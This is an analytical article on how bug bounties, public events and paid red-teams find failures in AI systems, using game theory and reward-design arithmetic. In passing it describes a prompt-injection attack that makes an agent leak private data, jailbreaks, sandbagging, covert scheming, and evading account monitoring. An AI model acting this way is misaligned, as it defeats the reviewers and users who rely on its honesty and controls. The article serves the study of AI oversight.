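# Crowdsourced and paid review of AI systems: which failures each one finds

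## How AI systems are reviewed and what coverage means

AI developers search their systems for failures before and after release in two broad ways. In open review, people outside the company decide whether and where to look, and they earn money only if they find something, or earn nothing at all. Open review includes bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders for each accepted report of a failure within a stated scope), competitions, public events and complaints from ordinary users. In paid central review, a developer, an auditor or a government selects the reviewers, gives them a task and pays them regardless of what they find. Both kinds of review include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails.

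A failure is any behaviour of an AI system that its developer or the public would want corrected. Failures include security holes, harmful answers, biases and hidden tendencies, and there is no reason to expect one search method to be good at finding all of them. Nobody appears to have directly compared a crowd with a paid team by giving both the same AI system and the same budget, so the evidence has to come from theory, from older fields such as software security, and from reviews of AI systems that used one method or the other.

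### The forms of review

| Form | Who chooses the target | Who pays, and for what | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The developer sets the scope; hunters choose within it | The developer, for each accepted report | The public product |
| Competition | The organiser sets the task | The organiser or a sponsor, for the best entries | Whatever the organiser opens to entrants |
| Public event | The organiser picks the model; visitors pick their attacks | Often nobody; sometimes the organiser, in prizes | A chat window or programming interface, for a few days |
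| User report | Nobody; the user runs into the failure | Nobody | The user's own conversations |
| Internal team | The developer | The developer, in salaries | Potentially everything |
| Contracted experts | The developer, with some input from the experts | The developer, for time worked | Versions that the developer selects, some of them unreleased |
| Government institute | The institute, by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers, in salaries | Often early access, sometimes internal documents |
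| Independent auditor | The auditor and the developer negotiate | Donors, the developer or both, for the assessment | Mostly the public product; more in a few pilots |

Some programs combine features of open and central review. The public bounty for safety problems that OpenAI (2026) launched in March left out jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and reserved certain kinds of harm for private campaigns, to which researchers must apply. OpenAI selects the reviewers for these campaigns, as in central review, but still pays them by result.

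Developers have more control when they contract experts. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a process in which internal teams set the first priorities from what they know of the model, outside experts refine or widen them, and the company decides which version the testers receive. Experts who test an early model without safeguards learn what it is capable of, but they may learn nothing about gaps in safeguards added later. OpenAI (2026) noted in August that some outside cybersecurity tests use lowered safeguards and so do not show how the public product ordinarily behaves. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its launch.

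According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its third-party assessors whatever they find, though some decline. But it reviews and approves what they publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, runs on donations instead of fees, but it still depends on AI companies for access to their models and free usage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessors need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, which may press them to soften what they report.

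Governments have their own reviewers. Britain's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 people in technical roles on a budget of £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and CAISI later red-teamed the released system.

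What reviewers can see depends on their access, which Brundage and colleagues divide into four kinds:

- Black-box access lets a reviewer send inputs and study the outputs.
- Gray-box access adds a partial view of the workings, such as the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before an answer) or the probabilities behind its choice of words.
- White-box access opens the model's weights, architecture and internal activations.
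- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, logs, internal documents, the ability to train the model further, and "helpful-only" variants that refuse nothing.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. A few arrangements have since given evaluators more access. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 red-teaming of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems, which members of the public could not have attempted.

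Privileged access can also prevent a tester from checking some of a company's defences. Companies monitor accounts, for instance to catch someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. A tester whose account gets special treatment cannot learn whether that monitoring works. Testing it requires someone the company treats like any other customer. That person needs legal protection more than inside access, because the test may break the terms of use.

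### The 2020 proposal

Bounties for AI failures came out of computer security. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties" alongside third-party audits, red-team exercises and incident sharing. One of its 59 authors, JB Rubinovitz, had explored bias bounties earlier. Brundage and colleagues argued that people with no tie to a developer had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems and no formal process for reporting them, so they went to the press or social media. A bounty would give them a channel and a payment. They also allowed for paying when a flaw has no fix, because accurate documentation of the flaw is still useful to users.

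They warned that "some system properties can be difficult to discover even with bounties" and that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance. In a 2021 follow-up, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues noted that Twitter had offered bounties for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. They also insisted that bounties do not shift the burden from developers, who should put more resources into finding problems before release. At that time, much of the knowledge about harms from AI came from academics and journalists with limited access and often hostile relations with the companies they studied.

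### Coverage

The warning about properties that bounties miss is a claim about coverage, which is the share of a system's failures in a given class that a review finds. If a model has 50 failures of some class and a review finds 10, coverage of that class is 20%. Reviewers almost never know the total number of failures, so a bounty that brings in 300 valid reports may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. Maximum severity is also hard to establish. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2026 that the worst behaviour an evaluation uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

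The total number of failures is hard to define, even in principle. A jailbreak that works in a thousand wordings could count as one failure or as a thousand. Developers also update their models, sometimes during an evaluation, so any coverage figure applies to only one version of a system.

Two methods can partly make up for not knowing the total number of failures. A developer can plant known flaws and count how many the reviewers find. This gives exact coverage of the planted flaws, but it indicates coverage of natural flaws only if they are about as hard to find. Alternatively, two teams can search independently and compare lists. Suppose team A finds 40 failures, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If team B also found 30% of all failures, the system contains about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. For AI failures, the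 estimate will usually be too low because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap. The estimate also excludes any failure that neither team could see with the access it had.

Measuring coverage separately for each class of failure reveals gaps that an overall figure can hide. A review that finds 90 of 100 rude outputs but misses the only hidden backdoor has an overall coverage of 89%, although its coverage of backdoors is 0%.

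### Seeing a failure and proving it

A failure's observability and verifiability strongly affect whether a given kind of review will catch it. Observability is how well a reviewer can see, with the access they have, that the failure has occurred. Verifiability is how well a judge can confirm a reported failure in order to pay for it. The two often go together, but all four combinations of high and low exist.

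Some failures are easy to see and confirm. For example, an attacker plants text on a web page, and a victim's AI agent reads it and sends the victim's private data to the attacker. The attacker sees the data arrive, and a judge can rerun the attack and count how often it works. OpenAI requires attacks in this category to work at least 50% of the time.

In other cases, reviewers can see the output but find it hard to decide whether it is a failure. At a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, the organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model's published documentation, and participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce it. Even so, CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that a team of judges spent the whole weekend assessing each submission by hand, and that what counts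 as a harm often remained subjective. Judging is harder still when it requires expertise. A tester can read a model's detailed answer on a laboratory procedure without knowing whether the procedure would work, and the judge may not know either. In 2024, OpenAI listed as a limit of red-teaming that people need more knowledge to judge a model's outputs as models become more capable.

No applicant can see a small bias in a lending system, but anyone with the full records can calculate it, and a second analyst can check the calculation in an afternoon.

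Sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, is hard both to notice and to confirm. A sandbagging model looks just like a weaker model from the outside. If somebody does suspect sandbagging, a judge has to decide whether the poor score reflects intent or inability, and rerunning the test won't settle this because it will give the same poor score.

### Four classes of failure

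Failures fall into four classes according to what a reviewer needs in order to see them.

Some failures are visible in a single output, such as instructions for a crime, an openly bigoted statement, or somebody's personal data. Anyone with black-box access can find these failures, and coverage depends mostly on how many different things people try.

**Visible but rare.** One output still suffices, but it seldom occurs. Developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. If query *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of producing the failure, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is

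1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*),

which reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ when every query carries the same risk. Take a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. In 10,000 test prompts the chance of meeting it is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. A tester who wanted a 95% chance would need some 300,000 prompts. A million user conversations, on the other hand, will contain the failure about ten times on average, and the odds that they contain none are roughly 1 in 22,000.

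The crowd of users has less of an advantage than this suggests, because people often leave reporting to others. If each of the ten occurrences had a 1% chance of being reported, the chance that the developer received at least one report would again be about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The arithmetic also assumes that test prompts resemble ordinary use, but a skilled red-teamer does not sample at random. If she has some idea of what to look for, she may find in an hour a failure that random testing would miss for months.

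Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting a model's risk over many queries from a much smaller sample. They estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow with the number of queries in a regular way, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest (on a suitably transformed scale) and extend it. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful only for failures somebody has already thought of, because testers must define the behaviour in advance. It also assumes that the mix of queries in deployment is the same as in the test.

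**Visible only in aggregate.** Here no single output is wrong. Suppose a system approves 50% of applicants from one group and 52% of equally qualified applicants from another. The standard formula for the number of cases needed per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). An applicant sees only one decision, and even an advocacy organization that gathered 100 cases from each group would find no gap, or a gap in the wrong direction, about four times in ten. Large gaps are much easier to detect. Telling 50% from 60% takes fewer than 400 cases per group.

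The real example in the 2020 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the racial bias that Ziad Obermeyer and his co-authors found in an algorithm affecting millions of patients. Uncovering it took significant analysis and resources. Whether outsiders can do such work depends on the system. One determined person can send a public chatbot 20,000 queries that differ only in the applicant's name, but the evidence about a hospital's or bank's internal model is in records that the institution holds.

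**Some failures are hidden from anyone without inside access**, because outsiders could not recognise them from any number of outputs. In 2025, OpenAI gave several outside assessors direct access to its models' chain of thought, and explained that some cases of sandbagging or scheming (covertly pursuing an aim that the developer did not intend) might be visible only there. This class also includes failures in systems that a company runs internally and never releases. Adding more reviewers without such access does not help to find these failures, whatever the reward. Paid reviewers are not necessarily better placed to find them, since most have had the same black-box access as the public. Which failures belong in this class also depends on what developers disclose. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill can examine the internals, although the training data may stay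 out of reach.

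## Why people leave reporting to others

Outsiders often see a failure and don't report it. Reporting takes time, and a fix benefits every user, including those who did not help. Leaving a task to others because you benefit either way is called free-riding. It explains how a large crowd can stay silent about a failure that every member has seen, although people in experiments volunteer more readily than the simplest model of free-riding predicts.

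### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which one person's action benefits a whole group. In an AI version, *N* users have all seen the same failure. If at least one reports it, the developer fixes it and each user gains *b*. Each user who reports it gives up *c*, which is less than *b*, and all the users decide without knowing what the others will do.

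A lone witness reports, because *b* − *c* is better than nothing. With several witnesses, the game has *N* stable outcomes in which exactly one person reports. But Hillenbrand and Winter (2017) point out in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty* that people who cannot communicate will struggle to settle on who that should be. In the remaining equilibrium, each person reports with the same probability *p*, set so that nobody would gain by behaving differently.

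To find *p*, compare the two choices. Reporting yields *b* − *c* for certain. Silence yields *b* unless all the others are silent too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). The two choices are equally good when

(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*.

The chance that nobody at all reports is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and so

chance of silence = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

If reporting costs a fifth of what each person gains from a fix (*c*/*b* = 0.2), the results are:

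| People who see the failure | Chance that a given person reports | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 20% |

Extra witnesses make a report less likely, because each person's drop in willingness to report more than offsets the larger number of people who could. Each person's expected payoff stays at *b* − *c*, the same as if they had reported the failure themselves.

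### What people do in experiments

People hold back when others could act. In the best-known experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) staged an emergency and varied how many people each subject believed had witnessed it. According to *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), 85% of subjects reported the emergency when they thought they were the only witness, 62% when they thought there was one other, and 31% when they thought there were four others. If witnesses act independently, the chance of at least one report is about 85% in all three cases. But subjects took longer to respond when they thought there were more witnesses, averaging 52 seconds when alone and 166 seconds when they believed they were one of five.

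The prediction that larger groups fail more often has less support. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, notes that experiments typically do not confirm it. Axel Franzen asked 203 people whether they would volunteer in groups of 2 to 101, when volunteering cost half the benefit. Bergstrom and colleagues report that the share of volunteers levelled off at about 30% in groups larger than seven. At that rate, a group of nine would have no volunteer 4% of the time, whereas the formula gives 46%. In experiments by Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith, subjects played repeatedly for money. They also volunteered more often than predicted in groups of six or more, but less often in pairs.

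These results probably overstate how often users would report a failure in an AI system. The subjects knew that there was a problem and that one volunteer would solve it, and volunteering took almost no effort. Someone who gets a strange answer from a chatbot may have to find the right form, reproduce the answer and explain what is wrong with it.

### Unequal costs, communication and private stakes

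The model assumes that reporting takes everyone the same effort, which makes crowds look worse than they are. If the effort is instead spread evenly between zero and *b*, and people know only their own, those whose effort is below some cutoff report. The chance that nobody reports is then 25% with two witnesses, 14% with ten, 3% with a hundred and 0.5% with a thousand. If reporting took everyone the same average effort (*c*/*b* = 0.5), the chance would also be 25% with two witnesses, but it would rise towards 50% as the crowd grew. A large crowd does better when effort varies because it probably includes somebody for whom reporting takes almost no effort, such as a security researcher who writes reports every day.

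This works only if some people can report at almost no cost. When even the lowest possible cost is well above zero, the chance that nobody in a huge crowd reports approaches that cost divided by *b*. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2025) shows that as a group with unequal costs grows, the chance of success may keep falling, but average welfare still rises. Each member's expected payoff approaches that of a person with the lowest possible cost.

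The requirement that *c* be less than *b* is a more serious limitation. A user who will probably never see a particular wrong answer again gains almost nothing from its correction, and the ten minutes it takes to report it may well be worth more to her. If that is true of everyone, no selfish user will report the error, however large the crowd, even when the fix would be worth millions to them collectively.

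Communication helps, since Diekmann found that the game determines what a rational player should do only if players can talk freely. A public list of known failures lets users check whether anyone has already reported what they saw. But people who can see what others do can also wait for someone else to act. Weesie's *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1994) analysed this version, in which players choose how long to wait. Collecting volunteers centrally and picking only one to do the work doesn't solve the problem either. Bergstrom's *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (2012) showed that larger groups are still more likely to produce no volunteer.

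A private stake, meaning a personal gain or loss for the reporter, changes the calculation more directly. Let *g* be what a person gains from making the report herself, such as a refund, public credit or satisfaction. This gain reduces *c* to *c* − *g*, so the chance that nobody in a large crowd reports falls from *c*/*b* to (*c* − *g*)/*b*. In the example with *c*/*b* = 0.2, a private gain of half *c* cuts that chance from 20% to 10%. If *g* exceeds *c*, everybody reports.

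Whether people report a failure depends partly on whether they alone gain from reporting it. A customer whom an AI agent has charged twice must complain to get her money back, but one who dislikes the agent's tone, even strongly, can wait for someone else to complain. The difference between private and shared losses also mattered in a field experiment on road building in Indonesian villages.

Bergstrom and colleagues measured how many people will volunteer even when others could do it. They gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of each group. Any member with a bonus could offer to give up part of it to help the member without one. In some sessions, giving up $1 brought that member $9. In others, giving up $4 brought $6. Only the first volunteer paid, so a person who volunteered at the first possible instant apparently wanted to be the one who helped. At a cost of $1, 22% of subjects volunteered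 immediately when donors were anonymous, and 36% did when the experimenters named the donors at the end. At $4, the figures were 15% and 19%. Group size made no detectable difference.

Even at 15%, a group of 30 would have more than a 99% chance of including at least one such person. But some of these subjects may have been less eager than they looked. When the experimenters asked afterwards, about a quarter of the instant volunteers in three of the four treatments, and about half in the fourth, said they would rather somebody else paid.

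Outside the laboratory, the share of people who volunteer regularly can be tiny. Bergstrom and colleagues cite figures of about 30,000 active editors and 500 million monthly users for English Wikipedia, or one editor for every 17,000 users. If people who regularly report AI failures were that rare, a failure seen by 1,000 users would have about a 6% chance of reaching one of them, and a failure seen by 50,000 would have about a 95% chance. Volunteers also become rarer as the task gets harder. Unpaid donors supply the United States with blood, but donating plasma takes much longer, and more than 80% of American plasma comes from paid donors.

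### Not seeing and not acting

So far everyone has seen the failure. Suppose now that *M* people use a system and each meets the failure with probability *s*. A witness doesn't know how many others have met it. Any other user will report it only if they both see it and act, which has probability *s* × *p*, so a witness is indifferent between reporting and silence when

(1 − *s* × *p*)^(*M* − 1) = *c*/*b*.

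If the failure is rare enough, no value of *p* up to 1 satisfies this equation. Every witness then does better by reporting, and the failure goes unreported only if nobody sees it, which has probability (1 − *s*)^*M*. If the failure is more common, witnesses start to rely on each other, and the chance that nobody reports it is the same as in the original game.

With many users and *c*/*b* = 0.2, people start leaving reports to others once a failure has more than 1.6 witnesses on average. Below that level, a failure goes unreported only when nobody meets it, which happens 61% of the time with an average of 0.5 witnesses and 37% with an average of one. From 1.6 witnesses upwards, the chance that a failure goes unreported stays at 20%, whether the average is ten or ten thousand. With averages that high, almost all unreported failures were seen by people who left reporting to others.

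Hillenbrand and Winter found experimental support for the idea behind this result, that people act more readily when they might be the only one who can. They compared groups of exactly three with groups that might contain one, three or five people. For a cost of 40% of the benefit, their model predicts that uncertainty about group size raises the volunteering rate from 36% to 58%, and their subjects did volunteer more when the size was uncertain. But a user of an AI system may misjudge how many others have seen the same failure. If she mistakes a one-in-a-million answer for the system's usual behaviour, she will assume that others have reported it, and the developer may never hear of it.

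Paid reviewers can also leave work to each other. Cheng (2005) showed in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding people to the same check can make a system less reliable because each relies on the rest. Paid central review can avoid this by making one named person responsible for each check, so that person has no one else to rely on. Several contractors who are given the same instructions and have no record of who checked what are in much the same position as the crowd.

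### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Reporting a failure that you have already seen is a yes-or-no choice, but people can search for failures with more or less effort. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguished three ways in which individual efforts combine to protect a shared system, and illustrated them with the walls of a city:

- Under total effort, protection depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when builders together strengthen one wall.
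- Under weakest link, it depends on the smallest effort, as when attackers come over the lowest stretch of the wall.
- Under best shot, it depends on the largest effort, as when the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

When the result depends on everyone's total effort or on the single best effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. When it depends on the weakest effort, nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated person, so that person sets the level for everyone.

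Varian also showed that in the total-effort case with identical people, the total amount of voluntary work stays the same as the group grows, even though the amount worth doing increases. Suppose that *X* hours of searching find a share 1 − e^(−*X*/100) of a system's failures, finding all of them is worth $10,000 to each user, and an hour of searching costs $50. Users acting for themselves stop after 69 hours in total, when they have found half of the failures, because another hour would cost any one of them more than it would be worth to that user. With 100 users, it would be worth searching for 530 hours in total and finding 99.5% of the failures. With a million users, it would be worth searching even longer, but the volunteers would still stop at 69 hours.

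When some people find searching easier than others do, a larger group helps if the result depends on total effort, because the group is more likely to include someone who can search easily. But adding people also makes it more likely that someone will find any effort hard, which hurts the group if the result depends on its weakest link.

Finding a single failure is mostly a best-shot problem, since one good report is enough. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, whose work Varian builds on, found that efficiency in this case generally requires work only from the people who can do it with the fewest resources. If a specialist needs a week to find a flaw and an amateur needs ten years, it makes more sense to hire the specialist than to invite a thousand amateurs. Broad coverage is closer to total effort, but only if people search in different places. A hundred people trying the same popular jailbreak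 will find little more than one of them would. Defending against an attacker is a weakest-link problem, because the attacker can use Zulu if reviewers have tested a model's safeguards thoroughly in English but hardly at all in Zulu.

Ginzburg's model suggests that large, well-connected communities will be better at finding easy failures than hard ones. In the model, voters put effort into checking a fact and share what they find with their connections. More connections give each voter more people to learn from, but they also lead each voter to search less. If successful searches usually succeed early, voters lose little by searching less, and better-connected voters end up knowing more. They end up knowing less if success usually takes long work. An offensive answer that turns up within minutes resembles the easy fact, while a backdoor that takes weeks of tests to expose resembles the hard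 one. Ginzburg offers no data, though, and bug hunters who compete for a payment have a reason to keep searching that his voters lack.

### When enough eyeballs find everything

Open-source programmers have a more hopeful saying, from Eric Raymond: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." For example, if each of 5,000 people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding and reporting a flaw, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.999^5,000, or less than 1%.

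Raymond's argument assumes that each person has some chance of finding the flaw, which rules out failures that only someone with inside access can recognise. It also assumes that people search fairly independently, which they don't when they all speak the same language or copy the same prompts. Finally, it assumes that people remain equally willing to report as the crowd grows. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, a tenfold increase in witnesses cuts each person's chance of reporting by about nine-tenths. Raymond's claim is therefore most plausible where people have their own reasons to report, as programmers do when they need the software to work for them.

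Even under good conditions, the last flaws take very long to find. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) accepts that Raymond's claim tends to hold, but describes a pattern in which the chance that a flaw survives *t* units of searching is 1/*t*. A tenth of the flaws survive ten units of searching, and a hundredth survive a hundred. More searching will always find more flaws, but each tenfold reduction in the number left takes nine times as much work as all the searching before it.

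Failures that are visible only in aggregate pose a different problem, because detecting them can take thousands of cases and each affected person has only one or a few. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models a group that succeeds only if a certain fraction of its members take on the burden of participating. As the group grows, its chance of success approaches one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction shrinks. Organisation brings substantial gains where unorganised groups would almost certainly fail. To detect biased lending, an advocacy group could collect loan decisions from applicants, or an auditor could obtain the lender's records without needing volunteers.

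### Predictions that data could refute

If failures go unreported because nobody sees them, they should be rare, visible only in aggregate, or hidden from outsiders. More users should then increase reports of the rare ones, and better access should reveal the hidden ones, but a shorter form or public credit should make little difference. If reports of supposedly rare failures jumped after a developer simplified its form, that would count against this explanation, because it would mean people had already been seeing those failures without reporting them.

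If failures go unreported because no user has a reason to report them, they should be common and mildly annoying, and reporting them should bring no refund or credit. The developer would find thousands of occurrences in its logs but receive only a handful of reports. Making reporting easier or rewarding it should increase the number of reports, while doubling the number of users should add few.

A developer could test these explanations by planting a harmless flaw, showing it to 10 users in one trial and 10,000 in another, and telling them how many others had received it. If the equal-cost volunteer's dilemma describes their behaviour and *c*/*b* is 0.2, both trials should produce between one and two reports on average. If a fixed share of people report whatever others do, the larger trial should produce about a thousand times as many reports as the smaller one. No reports in either trial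 would suggest that the flaw was too trivial to report or that nobody recognised it as a flaw. The developer could ask the users afterwards whether they had noticed anything wrong, to find out which.

If Ginzburg's model is right, a community of unpaid searchers should find more of the easy failures and fewer of the hard ones as it grows and shares its findings more widely. Records of software bounties show what happens when the number of searchers grows, but they are an imperfect test of this prediction because those searchers are paid.

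## How reward rules decide what gets searched

Bounty hunters compete with each other because a developer normally pays only one of them for each failure. An extra searcher raises the chance that somebody finds the failure but lowers each other searcher's chance of being paid. How many people look for a given kind of failure therefore depends on the size of the prize, the difficulty of the search and the chance that a judge accepts the report.

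### Who enters a bounty

Suppose that looking for a certain failure costs each searcher *c* in time, and that each one who looks has a probability *p* of finding it. The developer pays *V* to one finder, picking at random if there are several. With *k* searchers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. All of them are equally likely to end up with the prize, so each expects to earn

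*V* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) ÷ *k*.

People keep entering until one more would push this amount below *c*.

In a hypothetical example, a search costs $500, the prize is $10,000, and the failure is easy to find (*p* = 0.1). Sixteen searchers can expect $509 each, but a seventeenth would lower that to $490, less than the search costs, so only 16 enter. Together they have an 81% chance of finding the failure. If the system contains many failures like this one, they can be expected to find 81% of them. If the failure is ten times harder to find (*p* = 0.01), the first searcher would expect only $100, so nobody searches until the prize exceeds *c*/*p*, which is $50,000. A prize of $60,000 draws 38 searchers, who together have a 32% chance of success.

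Coverage depends almost entirely on the ratio of *p* × *V*, a lone searcher's expected earnings, to *c*. For the easy failure, that ratio is 2. To reach the same ratio for the hard failure, the developer would have to offer $100,000, which would draw 159 searchers and give an 80% chance that at least one of them finds it.

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, analysed a more general version in which search costs differ and people know only their own. They found that even an unlimited crowd may miss the object, unless some people can search at no cost or enjoy it. In one of their examples, each searcher has a 50% chance of success and costs range from a quarter of the prize to one and a quarter times the prize. The chance that somebody succeeds is 48% with 10 people invited and 74% with 100, but it never exceeds 80%, however many people are invited. If costs start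 at zero instead, inviting 100 people is enough for a 99% chance.

Inviting more people can reduce the chance of success. If most people's costs are close to the value of the prize, a little more competition deters many of them from searching. In another of the examples, the chance of success drops from 31% with two people invited to 29% with four. This happens only when the object is fairly easy to find. If it is hard enough to find, searchers rarely reduce each other's chance of winning the prize, so a larger pool always helps.

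### When judges reject valid reports

Unreliable judging drives searchers away from easy failures too. Suppose the developer's judges have only a 60% chance of accepting an easy failure as genuine. The $10,000 prize is then worth $6,000 on average, only 4 searchers remain, and coverage falls from 81% to 34%. The developer also dismisses four in ten of the failures that searchers find, so it learns of only 21% of easy failures. The drop is smaller if the judges decide on each report separately, because a second finder may succeed where the first did not. Then 7 people search, and they find 52% of easy failures.

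If *a* is the chance that a judge accepts a valid report, nobody enters unless *a* × *p* × *V* is at least *c*. The prize needed therefore rises when a failure is harder to find or harder to prove, and the two effects multiply. With 60% acceptance, the hard failure needs a prize of more than $83,000 to attract its first searcher. If no judge can ever confirm a failure, *a* is zero and no prize will attract searchers motivated by money.

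Making failures easier to prove can draw people to search for them as effectively as paying more. Raising the acceptance rate for reports of the easy failure from 60% to 100% brings in as many people as raising the prize from $10,000 to about $16,700. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes a framework for making bias easier to prove, in which submitters supply certificates and the organiser has techniques for checking them. Such techniques won't help with failures like sandbagging, where nobody yet knows what would count as proof.

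### Strong pay for measurable work

People have less reason to search for a hard-to-prove failure when its expected payment is low, and they can also neglect it because something else pays better. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only the first. The running example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, so the teacher may neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

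The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured work on the first task. The best rate is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, while *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly the cost of further effort on each task rises as the worker does more of it. In the denominator, *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk and *σ*² is the error in the measurement. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, *C*₁₂ is positive, and the best rate falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. If an hour on either task is equally tiring, the worker will put all their effort into the measured task at any positive rate. An employer who needs some of both should then pay a fixed wage with no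 bonus.

The same thing can happen in a bounty when skilled searchers are scarce. Suppose that 20 hunters each have time for one search and choose between two classes of failure. Both have *p* = 0.1 and a $10,000 prize, but judges always accept the first class and accept the second only 60% of the time. Sixteen hunters choose the first class and four choose the second, which gives coverage of 81% and 34%. If the developer doubles the prize for the first class, all 20 choose it, because each expects $878 there and would expect only $600 as the sole hunter searching the second class. Coverage rises to 88% for the first class and falls to zero for the second.

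This result depends on the pool staying fixed at 20 people. If new people could join at a cost of $500 each, four of them would enter the second class and coverage would return to 34%. Strong rewards for provable failures therefore do less harm to the search for other failures when more people could join the work. Millions of people may be able to write prompts that produce rude answers, but far fewer could run a statistical study of bias.

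Lowering the reward for easy failures is also a weaker remedy in a bounty than in a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how the employer divides it. But a bounty hunter who loses the reward for one class of failure will more likely move to another company's bounty than to an unpaid class at the same company. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that many AI bounties exclude bias and misinformation, so hunters already earn nothing for finding those failures.

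Bug hunters seem to weigh their chances when choosing what to look for. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of bounties, experts spend no effort on minor bugs when severe ones offer a higher expected payoff relative to effort. In interviews for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), three hunters who specialised in severe bugs cared about large rewards for them, while three others looked mainly at the pay for low- and medium-severity bugs because they thought they were unlikely to find anything critical. But eight interviewees said other motives mattered more to them than money, and one looked for programs that pay nothing because their bugs are easier to find.

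### What it takes to get a hard failure searched

The table shows several remedies applied to the hard failure from the first example, which turns up in one search out of a hundred. The numbers are again illustrative and are based on the assumption that judges accept every valid report.

| What the developer offers | Searches | Chance of finding the hard failure | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
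| A $10,000 prize | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| A $60,000 prize | 38 | 32% | $19,000 |
| A $100,000 prize | 159 | 80% | $80,000 |
| $500 each to 38 hired reviewers | 38 | 32% | $19,000 |
| A $10,000 prize, plus $6,000 for a halfway result that one search in ten reaches | 9 | 9% | $4,500 |
| A $10,000 prize, plus $5,000 for a planted failure that everyone finds | 12 | 11% | $6,100 |

In this simple model, each search costs the developer about $500 under every offer, because competition pushes what searchers expect to earn down to what searching costs them. The remedies differ in how much the developer has to promise, who bears the risk of finding nothing, and whether people look where the developer wants them to.

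**Larger prizes.** Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan worked out the best prize for a very large crowd. If finding the failure is worth *W* to the developer and *c* is the lowest search cost, it is

*V* = *W* × *c* × ln(*Wp*/*c*) ÷ (*Wp* − *c*).

For the hard failure, a developer that values the discovery at $1 million should offer a prize of about $158,000, which gives 95% coverage. One that values it at $100,000 should offer about $69,000, which gives 50% coverage, and one that values it at less than $50,000 should offer no prize. A developer that bears little of the harm from a failure may therefore rationally offer nothing for finding it, even if the public would benefit greatly from its discovery.

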